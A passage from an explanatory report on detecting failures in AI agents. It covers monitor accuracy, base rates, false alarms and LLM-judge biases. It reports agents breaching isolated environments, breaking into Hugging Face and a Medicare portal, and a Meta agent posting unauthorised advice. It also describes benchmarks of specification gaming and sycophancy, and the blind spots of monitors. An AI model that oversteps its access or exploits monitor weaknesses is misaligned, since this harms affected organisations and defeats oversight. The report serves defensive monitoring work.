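| Malicious instructions in web pages | 94% | 6% | 0.94 | 97% | 87% | 0.68 |
| False material in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 0.54 | 89% | 30% | 0.81 |

Flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.67 in this test. The combined autoencoder did no better than that at detecting bias and did worse at detecting false material in the database.

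The web page attack was the easiest for the autoencoder to detect because it greatly changed the agents' behaviour. The pages led them to follow one deceptive link after another, much like the loop of 15 tool calls. The autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.94 using only measurements of how the agents worked, without any text. LogBERT, an older detector that uses only the sequence of logged events, scored 0.96. These scores do not apply to all malicious instructions in web pages, because an attack that caused a single improper payment might leave the sequence of events almost unchanged.

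The false database material had the opposite effect. The agents retrieved and used it normally, so the evidence was in the text. The text autoencoder had an F1 of 0.71, but adding the other measurements reduced it to 0.54. When Solomon and colleagues instead merged the two kinds of data before compression, F1 rose to 0.75, although the scores for hallucination and bias fell. Adding data can therefore make a detector worse if much of that data is irrelevant to the failure.

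A biased answer can also take the same steps and the same amount of time as an unbiased one. The judge did better because it could compare the answer with the question. Another detector, toxic-bert, a classifier trained to find offensive language, caught 97% of the biased runs but also flagged 87% of the unbiased ones. The test used questions about stereotypes, so the classifier probably reacted to the subject in both kinds of run.

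The hallucination result is harder to interpret. For this test, Solomon and colleagues built a question-answering application called HalluCheck (unrelated to the HaluCheck benchmark). One agent answers a question about a passage, another checks the answer, and a third tries to guess the original question from the answer and the passage. The run counts as a hallucination if the third agent's guess differs too much from the real question. A judge could reasonably consider such a guess sound, which may partly explain why its recall was only 21%.

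The labels for the first agent's answers may also have favoured the autoencoder. An answer counted as a hallucination if it had no exact match with the reference, little word overlap and low similarity in meaning. *The Illusion of Progress* showed that word overlap penalises long answers. Several of the autoencoder's measurements reflect length, so some of its success may have come from identifying long answers. The researchers also left a margin between the two labels for uncertain cases, which suggests that the test omitted some of the difficult ones.

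BiasCheck, the application for bias, has similar limits. Each question has one correct option and two that reflect assumptions about people. An agent that chooses a wrong option counts as biased, even if it only misread the question. The test does not measure group disparity, because it never compares how the agents treat different people.

When the agents used o3-mini, the combined autoencoder's F1 for hallucination fell from 0.73 to 0.60, while its F1 for bias rose slightly to 0.71. Measurements of how the agents worked, without any text, gave an F1 of 0.80 for bias. Bias therefore sometimes leaves traces in an agent's behaviour, and the traces depend on the model. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini found 42% of the original hallucinations, twice as many as GPT-4o, though all of these models are now old.

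Training on runs already labelled as sound was another advantage. A company that trained on unlabelled traffic would include its agents' usual hallucinations and biases in the baseline.

The combined autoencoder took at most about 0.1 seconds per run, while the judge took 5 to 18 seconds. But the autoencoder raised many false alarms. If the three versions of the user-prompt attack are counted separately, it had an average false positive rate of 27% and a recall of 77%. In a service where 50 of 1,000 runs had failures, it would find about 38 of them and raise about 250 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues sent flagged runs to a language model for a second check, which cut false positives by about 60% on average. For the web page attack, this check removed all the false alarms but also reduced recall from 97% to 85%.

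### When unfamiliar data can be recognised

These detectors learn from normal runs but have to recognise kinds of runs they have never seen, an instance of the general problem called out-of-distribution detection. In 2022, Fang and colleagues began studying theoretically when a detector can approach the best possible performance as it receives more normal data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) concludes that there may be no single method that achieves this in every setting, whether researchers measure errors or AUROC. It also identifies settings where a detector can do so.

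Learning can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a monitor records only the amount of each refund, and half of all sound refunds are for $60 and half for $150. The failed refunds could all be for $60, or they could all be for $150. The sound refunds are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them will learn the same scores.

If the detector scores $60 as more suspicious, its AUROC is 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. In the first world, a failure ties with half of the sound refunds and outranks the rest. Reversing the scores swaps these results, and scoring both amounts equally gives 0.5 in each world. No detector can reach the best possible AUROC of 0.75 in both worlds, no matter how many sound refunds it is trained on. The monitor needs either some labelled failures or another measurement, such as whether the refund went to the right person.

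Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the earlier theory was too pessimistic about some cases. Uniform learning requires that the same amount of data be enough for every possible world. Non-uniform learning lets the amount depend on the world, and several problems that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned under this weaker standard.

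Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown number of sound procedures, all equally common, and anything else is a failure. A detector could memorise the procedures and flag everything new. Given enough runs, it would see every sound procedure and make no more errors. But no fixed number of runs is enough for every agent, since an agent could always have far more procedures than that. This approach is promising for a simple refund agent with a few dozen procedures, but much less so for a general assistant, because its deployer can't tell how many sound procedures the detector has yet to see.

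As with Karbasi and colleagues' result on hallucination, the difficulty comes from training the detector only on correct examples. A detector may still work well on a particular agent if the failures that matter for that agent are easy to distinguish from normal runs.

### When the baseline goes out of date

Even an accurate baseline can stop working when the agent changes. Solomon and colleagues tested this on agents that plan trips. Rewording one agent's description raised the false positive rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a weather tool raised it to 89%. Recall also rose, from 95% to 100%, but only because the detector flagged nearly everything.

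Changing the language model can disrupt a monitor just as much. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs from Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. Recalibrating it on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. A company that rents a model could face this problem whenever the provider updates the model.

Retraining takes little computation. The combined LumiMAS autoencoder trained in less than five minutes on a graphics processor and in a little over an hour without one. Collecting new runs and checking that they are sound takes more effort, and the old detector is unreliable in the meantime.

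Retraining a monitor on unchecked runs can make failures look normal. In the earlier example, a loop of 15 tool calls was 3.5 standard deviations from the average. Suppose a software update causes this loop in 10% of runs, and the monitor then retrains on all recent traffic. The average rises from 8 calls to 8.7 and the standard deviation from 2 to 2.8, so the loop is now only 2.2 standard deviations from the average. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would no longer flag it.

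A baseline can also keep behaviour that should no longer count as normal. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relationships between tools but cannot remove old ones. If a clinic starts requiring an identity check before every appointment, the old sequence without the check will still pass until someone rebuilds the rules from new runs.

Checks that do not depend on a baseline avoid some of this work. Dubey also wrote fixed checks that recalculate the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it made every required call. They transferred from Qwen to Llama without adjustment, catching all 110 failures and raising no false alarms on the ten sound runs. The checks transferred because the task specified which calls were necessary and how to calculate the answer. If a new tool or policy changes those requirements, someone has to update the checks too.

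## Rare failures, long runs and late alarms in live use

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in live use, even if the agent and its tools stay the same. Many benchmarks contain about as many failed runs as sound ones, but failures are usually much rarer in live use. Live runs can also be longer than test runs, which gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. An alarm may also be useless if it comes after the harmful step.

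### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose an agent completes N runs. If π is the base rate, πN of them are failures, and a detector with recall R flags RπN of those. The other (1 − π)N runs are sound, and a detector with false positive rate F flags F(1 − π)N of them. Dividing the flagged failures by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

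R is measured only on failures and F only on sound runs, so neither changes just because failures become rarer. Precision falls because a larger share of the flags fall on sound runs. For the same reason, half the flags from Advani's false-success classifier were wrong, although it found most of the failures.

The best-known detector in *StepShield*, an LLM judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 runs.

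| | 8.1% of runs are bad | One run in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 8,100 | 100 |
| Bad runs flagged | 7,727 | 95 |
| Sound runs flagged | 5,146 | 5,594 |
| Precision | 60% | 1.7% |

At the lower base rate, a reviewer would open about 60 flagged runs for every real failure. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A deployer would need to test about 3,000 sound runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

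*StepShield* measured the judge's false positive rate on 108 sound runs, and the judge flagged six of them. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Because of that uncertainty alone, precision at the higher base rate could be between about 42% and 76%.

### Where StepShield's figures come from

The researchers catalogued 127 patterns in which a coding agent departs from its task and causes or risks harm, for example by sending secrets to an outside server or deleting a database. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs for these patterns, with the agent completing the task faithfully in one run and departing from it at a chosen step in the other. The benchmark's records are therefore invented, and they are tidier than logs from real agents.

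The 60% precision is a projection. The researchers measured recall and false alarms on 216 runs, half of them bad, and took the base rate of 8.1% from a larger collection they had assembled themselves. They call this rate conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but those benchmarks give agents risky or harmful tasks. An agent that handles ordinary refunds may go wrong in this way far less often.

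The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, reported in an appendix. Its recall was 62% and its false positive rate was 36.4%, which would give a precision of 13% at the higher base rate. The researchers consider the smaller set more reliable because its runs come from incident patterns they had not used during development. They argue that the sound runs in the larger set were unusually hard for the judge, but this does not explain the drop in recall, which depends only on the bad runs.

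The rule-based detector's false alarm rate changed in the opposite direction, falling from 77.8% of sound runs in the small set to 18.6% in the large one. Which detector raises more false alarms therefore depends on the test set. This weakens the paper's conclusion that such rules are unsuitable for real-time monitoring.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

*StepShield* also measures whether an alarm comes in time to act on it. If s is the first bad step in a run, the early intervention rate is

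EIR = (bad runs first flagged between step s and step s + 3) / (all bad runs flagged).

An alarm before step s does not count as a success, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Recall measured over whole runs is flawed because it counts a false alarm on a harmless step as a success if the agent misbehaves later. The rule-based detector had a recall of 86% on the small set, but its alarms came on average five steps before the first bad step. Its early intervention rate was 23%, about the same as the 24% for flagging a random step. The judge's rate was 89%.

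The measure leaves out bad runs that the detector misses. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all bad runs flagged in time, which is 85% for the judge. Among the cases it detected, the judge flagged all the destructive actions within the three steps, but only 78% of the data thefts and 72% of the cases in which an agent gave itself extra access rights. There were only about 18 runs of each kind.

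A delay of three steps can be too long to prevent harm. If an agent refunds a kettle to the wrong person, even an alarm on the next step comes after the money has gone. The benchmark's detectors check each action before it takes effect, so an alarm at the bad step could prevent the harm. But on the larger set, only 34% of the judge's detections came within one step of the first bad one, 59% within three and 91% within ten.

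### False alarms accumulate over a run

A monitor that judges every step has many opportunities to be wrong about a sound run. If it wrongly flags each step with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate per step has a 39.5% chance of raising a false alarm during a 50-step run in which nothing goes wrong, and an 87% chance during a 200-step run. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% over 50 steps, the per-step rate would have to be about 0.02%.

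Run length also affects how to interpret published results. The runs in *StepShield* average 12.7 steps and never exceed 20. If the judge's errors are independent from step to step, a false positive rate of 5.6% per run corresponds to about 0.45% per step. At that rate, the judge would flag about 20% of sound 50-step runs.

Errors within a run are rarely independent, because whatever causes an error at one step is often still present at the next. Suppose 5% of a shop's sound runs involve wholesale customers, whose large orders look suspicious. The monitor wrongly flags 20% of the steps in those runs and none in any others. The average rate is still 1% per step, but only about 5% of sound 50-step runs trigger an alarm, compared with 39.5% if errors were independent. If the monitor flagged either every step of a run or none, at the same average rate, only 1% of sound runs would trigger an alarm.

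Dependence does not reduce the number of flagged steps. A thousand sound runs of 50 steps produce about 500 of them either way. Dependence reduces review work only if the monitor groups all the alarms from one run into a single case. It also concentrates the false alarms on certain kinds of run. In this example, nearly every wholesale order would go to review, and a monitor that blocks flagged steps would make the agent almost useless to wholesale customers.

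Long runs also make real failures harder to catch in time. On the larger set, the judge's early intervention rate was 71% for runs of three to eight steps and 47% for runs of 15 to 20. The rate rose from 52% when the judge received only the current step to 59% when it also received the previous five, but dropped to 55% when it received the whole history.

A monitor that examines only five steps at a time can't detect a pattern that develops over fifty. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. He said the same of coordination between several agents, which a monitor may detect only if it compares their runs.

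### Setting the threshold by review capacity

Reviewing alarms takes staff time. Suppose the shop's agent completes 10,000 runs a day, one in 1,000 is a failure, and the monitor performs as well as the judge did on the small set. The monitor would raise about 570 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, a typical time in Badave and colleagues' study, staff would spend 95 hours a day reviewing alarms to find nine or ten failures.

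It makes more sense to start from the number of cases that people can review:

1. The shop has two reviewers, who can each handle 42 cases in a seven-hour day, or 84 in total.
2. Almost all alarms will be false when failures are this rare, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.8%.
3. The operator collects the detector's scores on recent sound runs and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.8% of them exceed.
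4. The operator then measures recall at that threshold on labelled failures.

Step 3 needs a lot of data because only eight of 1,000 sound runs would lie above the threshold, so a few odd runs could move the threshold considerably. If recall is too low, the shop needs more reviewers, a better detector or fewer runs to monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on the riskiest uses, so an agent that runs compliance checks on loans would get more than one that summarises meetings.

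Reviewers make mistakes too, and probably make more when they face a stream of false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewers also need expert knowledge to judge many cases, such as whether an agent's decision to flag a bank customer was defensible or discriminatory.

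### The cost of judging every step

The judge's computing costs are small by comparison. *StepShield* puts the cost of checking 1,000 steps at $0.30 with GPT-4.1-mini, $0.40 with o4-mini and $15 with Claude Opus 4. For 10,000 runs of average length per day, the daily cost is $38, $51 or about $1,900, respectively.

A slightly more expensive judge can therefore pay for itself if it saves reviewers' time. On the small set, o4-mini caught 88% of the failures and wrongly flagged only one of the 108 sound runs. At those rates, the shop would get about 100 alarms a day instead of 570, for an extra $13, but would miss roughly one more failure a day. With only 108 sound runs tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, so the shop would have to test the judge on its own traffic first. All three models are now old, and prices have probably changed.

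Delay matters more if the monitor holds each action until the judge answers. With five earlier steps as context, the judge took 0.71 seconds per step, which adds about 36 seconds to a 50-step run. In another test, asking the judge to reason before each verdict took 2.8 times as long and raised the early intervention rate by only two percentage points. A deployer can limit the delay by holding only steps that are hard to undo, such as payments, and checking the others while the agent continues.

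### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Two-stage checking, in which a more accurate detector rereads only what a cheap one finds suspicious, reduces both computing costs and false alarms. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the combined rates are

R = R₁ × R₂ and F = F₁ × F₂.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of failures and 20% of sound runs, and the second stage is as accurate as the judge was on the small set. Together, the two stages would have a recall of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. With one failure in 1,000 runs, precision would rise from 1.7% with the judge alone to 7.7%, and the judge would read only about a fifth of the runs. The gain would be smaller if both stages wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless runs.

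A badly designed first stage can make the whole monitor worse. In the two-stage version that *StepShield* tested, fixed rules settled the steps they rated as clear and sent only the uncertain ones to the judge. The rules settled 74% of steps, which cut the cost from $0.30 to about $0.08 per 1,000 steps. But recall fell from 95.4% to 75.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 44.4%. The rules could clear a bad step or flag a sound one without the judge checking it. The first stage should miss very few bad steps, and it should raise alarms by itself only if its rules are precise.

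### What developers report about their own monitors

Published figures on monitors in real use are scarce. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, but their report for NIST mainly lists unsolved problems. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is after a monitor flags an anomaly. Another said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The report also cites a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

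In October 2026, OpenAI released some of the most detailed figures on monitoring. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The monitoring mostly covers training, testing and internal use, and outside the company it covers only selected deployments.

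Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system's several stages. Probes read the model's activations, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can then read the full record and decide whether a person should intervene. In September, a model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later.

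OpenAI also replayed its records of an incident in July, when its agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what had happened, so the replay does not show how the system would handle an unfamiliar failure.

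These figures describe how fast the monitor was in two cases where it worked. They do not include the number of alarms, the share that reviewers confirmed or the rate of false alarms, so readers cannot calculate precision from them.

A fast alarm does not guarantee a fast response either. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. The 27 June alert would count as a success when measuring a detector's recall. The Indian Express reports that the research organisation METR's list of ways a monitor can fail includes wrong clearance by a human reviewer.

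### The Medicare and Meta incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia runs Medicare, and the dates are in Australian time.

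| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the access internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the access by searching old records. It was reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face case, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026). The review covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI systems flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The first known signal therefore came from this review, about eight weeks after the event.

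The Australian government learned of the breach only from an email that OpenAI sent to a public address for security tips. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. More than a third of the total delay came after OpenAI had documented the incident, so no detector could have shortened that part.

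The agent's record may have contained a usable warning, because the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to Medicare. Arora argues in The Indian Express that a monitor should treat an agent's attempt to find another way in after a refusal as a warning sign. The rule is sensible, but agents are often refused for innocent reasons, such as an expired link, and then try another source. Before relying on the rule, a deployer would have to measure how many harmless runs it flags.

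Searching old records is also expensive. The Indian Express puts the reported cost of OpenAI's review at more than $500,000 a day. The company has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents.

The Meta incident of March 2026 was much shorter. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted its advice without permission. When the engineer followed the advice, company and user data became visible to staff not authorised to see it. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) says the exposure lasted about two hours, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says over two hours. Both rely on reporting by The Information.

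Neither account says who noticed the exposure or what alerted them. The two hours of exposure include the time Meta needed to restore the access controls, so detection may have been faster. A monitor that watched only the agent's actions would have recorded a forum post. A person made the change that exposed the data, and evidence of it would have been in the access logs.

### Why incidents cannot give a miss rate

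Incident reports cannot be used to calculate a miss rate because they include neither the number of missed failures nor the total number of failures. They leave out failures that nobody has discovered, and companies have little reason to announce the ones their monitors caught. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Incident databases also use different criteria.

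Suppose an agent fails 100 times and its monitor catches 95 of the failures. Two of the five it misses become public. Anyone who counted only those two would conclude that the monitor misses every failure, when it misses 5%. If the company published only the failures the monitor caught, the monitor would appear to miss none.

Reported delays are also biased toward shorter ones, because a failure is reported only after someone finds it, and the failures that stay hidden longest are the least likely to have been found. The Medicare access might still be unknown if the Hugging Face incident had not prompted OpenAI to search its records.

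A deployer can estimate the miss rate by having people check a random sample of runs the monitor did not flag. This is difficult when failures are rare. With one failure in 1,000 runs and the judge's recall of 95.4%, only about one unflagged run in 20,000 contains a failure. At ten minutes per run, reviewers would need an average of around 3,400 hours to find one. Planting failures in test runs takes far less work, but it measures recall only on failures the testers thought of, and Dubey found that natural failures can be much harder to detect.

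## How monitors that are models fail

Planted failures and human audits measure how often a monitor is wrong, but not why. If the monitor is a language model, some of its errors come from prompt details or model habits unrelated to whether the run was sound. Much of the evidence for this comes from tests in which an LLM judge chose the better of two answers. Monitors usually judge one run at a time, so these results are only a rough guide to how monitors fail.

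### Verdicts that change with order and wording

A language model's verdict depends on its whole prompt, including details that should not matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this in seven LLM judges. They used pairs of answers, one better than the other, and changed a single detail, such as the order of the answers or the tone of one. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge can change its verdict by chance. If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the effect of order is 8 percentage points.

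By this measure, order had an effect of 37 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points on GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 points on five judges from 2026. Older open models do much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. After a swap, they chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin each time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found order effects in judges that process images as well as text.

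Reactions to emotional tone have not faded in the same way. Lukassen and colleagues tested them with pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. The study included eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the clearer answer had an angry, sad, fearful or cheerful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges had a similar weakness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be justified.

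When given the same prompt again, the 2026 judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on everyday questions by chance alone. A monitor built on such a judge could therefore block a refund on one attempt and allow it on the next. The wording of the text that a monitor examines can also sway its verdict. Advani's judges reacted to confident closing messages, and Törnberg's models reacted to dialect.

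### Favour towards the judge's own and related outputs

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families assess answers from all four, though no model judged its own answers. When they compared how the four judges treated the same family's answers, every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families, gives 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi. But it mixes favouritism with quality, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

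The judges may favor answers from their own model family because that text is more familiar to them. On average, they gave each token about twice the probability in answers from their own family as in answers from others. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The analysis is correlational, so it does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

A stronger effect appears when an agent checks work it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate actions either in a new conversation or in the conversation that produced them. In one experiment, the models rated code patches, and software tests established which patches worked. Ratings given in a new conversation separated good patches from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up in the same conversation,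 and to 0.89 when the model wrote the patch and the rating in a single reply. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 as a follow-up.

Telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself produce this effect, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. The effect seems to come from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A deployer can avoid the effect by having the monitor judge each action in a new conversation, although a monitor from the same model family as the agent may still be biased towards the agent's actions.

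### Overconfident scores

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N verdicts fall in group b. If a judge reports 90% confidence in every verdict and is right in 67% of them, its calibration error is 23 percentage points.

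*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 reported 90% to 100% confidence in most verdicts but were right much less often. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 to 47 points, depending on the method used to obtain its confidence. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight newer decision models on everyday questions and found calibration errors of 7 to 25 points. The worst, Solar Decide, averaged 90% confidence but was right 67% of the time.

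Overconfidence matters most in two-stage monitoring, where a second detector or a person checks only the uncertain cases. Confidence can still help identify unreliable verdicts. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of verdicts with confidence below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer often reversed even confident verdicts, so the second stage would miss many of these errors. Better calibrated models were no less biased. Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy, so a judge can be well calibrated and still make the same mistake on every case of a certain kind.

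### Explanations that do not support the verdict

Many monitors explain their flags so that a reviewer can check them quickly. But the model also generates the explanation, and may write it to fit a verdict it reached for other reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by having models judge pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one by an older program. The summaries stayed the same, but the researchers hid the labels showing which system wrote each, gave the true labels, swapped them or added a meaningless badge. The judges' explanations often shifted to match the labels, even when the verdict stayed the same. The judges were steadier when they had to write notes with quotations from the source, could not edit them afterwards, and scored the summaries only from those notes. The study covers only summaries and gives no margins of error.

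A judge can also list the right evidence and then ignore it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked judges to decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. For the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen, the evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease wearing N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

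Four newer judges gave such one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence, despite instructions in the prompt not to. When Xu asked two of them about the conflict in a new conversation, they recognised it in about two-thirds of these cases. These two judges had therefore mostly found the evidence but failed to use it. Some of the "conflicting evidence" labels may be wrong, since nobody has independently checked them.

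A monitor can use a simple text search to check whether a quotation in an explanation appears in the run. This would catch invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the verdict.

### Miss rates and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests LLM judges on monitoring itself. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, on 3,010 samples of answers, code and reasoning. The samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a sound and a misbehaving response to the same task. They fall into three categories:

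- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 samples), such as help with a harmful request or insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 samples), in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one suggested in the prompt. "Bias" here means the influence of that suggestion, not unequal treatment of groups.
- **Specification gaming** (876 samples), in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful, for example by writing code that returns fixed answers to known tests.

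Overall miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false positive rates (correlation −0.54). For the four monitors with a published breakdown, the table gives both rates when the prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict.

| Monitor | Safety: missed | Safety: false positives | Sycophancy: missed | Sycophancy: false positives | Gaming: missed | Gaming: false positives |
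|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 29% | 25% | 18% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 47% | 33% | 21% | 10% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 40% | 24% | 18% | 21% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% | 52% | 49% | 14% | 38% | 47% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that monitors often miss sycophancy, but a monitor can have a high miss rate simply because it rarely flags anything. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall corrects for this, since a monitor that flags at random scores 0. By this measure, three of the four monitors did best on sycophancy, and three did worst on specification gaming. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 10% of the gaming cases, but largely because it flagged most of the sound ones too.

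The sycophancy samples may also be easier than real cases. Every misbehaving response ends in a wrong answer to a question with a known solution, so a monitor could detect it by solving the problem, even if it missed the suggestion. For some safety samples, the "sound" response is whichever of two replies to a harmful request people preferred. That reply may still be partly harmful, so some of the false positives may be correct flags.

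Asking the monitors to quote evidence for each flag mostly made them flag more. Across all categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to read too much into the text. Qwen3 14B was an exception, because its miss rate fell from 30% to 20% and its false positive rate also fell slightly, from 39% to 36%. A better prompt can therefore sometimes reduce both kinds of error instead of only making a monitor flag more or less readily.

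These false positive rates are too high for most live services. If 50 of 1,000 runs were failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simpler prompt would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 340 of the other 950. All four models are old, so newer ones may do better.

### Training that helps mainly with familiar failures

Yang and colleagues also built a training set of 153,581 samples, none of which appear in the test. They trained Qwen3 4B to detect kinds of misbehaviour that are easy to produce in large quantities, then used specification gaming to test whether the skill transferred to unseen failures. Training only on insecure code cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with false positives at 3%, but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. After training on the full set, the miss rate on specification gaming in code was 70%, still higher than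 the 49% before training.

A larger model, Qwen3 8B, had the same problem. The table compares it before and after training on the full set.

| Test | Missed before | Missed after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, code | 15% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Safety, questions | 17% | 13% | 40% | 12% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 60% | 19% | 5% | 10% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 53% | 28% | 8% | 10% |
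| Gaming, code | 43% | 78% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Gaming, questions | 37% | 42% | 13% | 0.9% |

The miss rates alone make the transfer look worse than it was. If 50 of 1,000 coding runs involved gaming, the untrained model would catch 28 of them and wrongly flag about 440 sound runs, while the trained one would catch 11 and wrongly flag about seven. The trained model would be more useful to a company with few reviewers, but dangerous if the company assumed that the absence of flags meant no gaming. Training had mainly made the model much less likely to flag anything unfamiliar. Training on HaluCheck's planted errors likewise helped little on other benchmarks of agent runs.

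### Why a second monitor catches fewer failures than expected

An obvious remedy for a fallible monitor is to add another. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures, and a shop reviews every run that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures. More generally, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 failures, the results would be as follows.

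| | Monitor B catches | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A catches | 72 | 8 |
| Monitor A misses | 8 | 12 |

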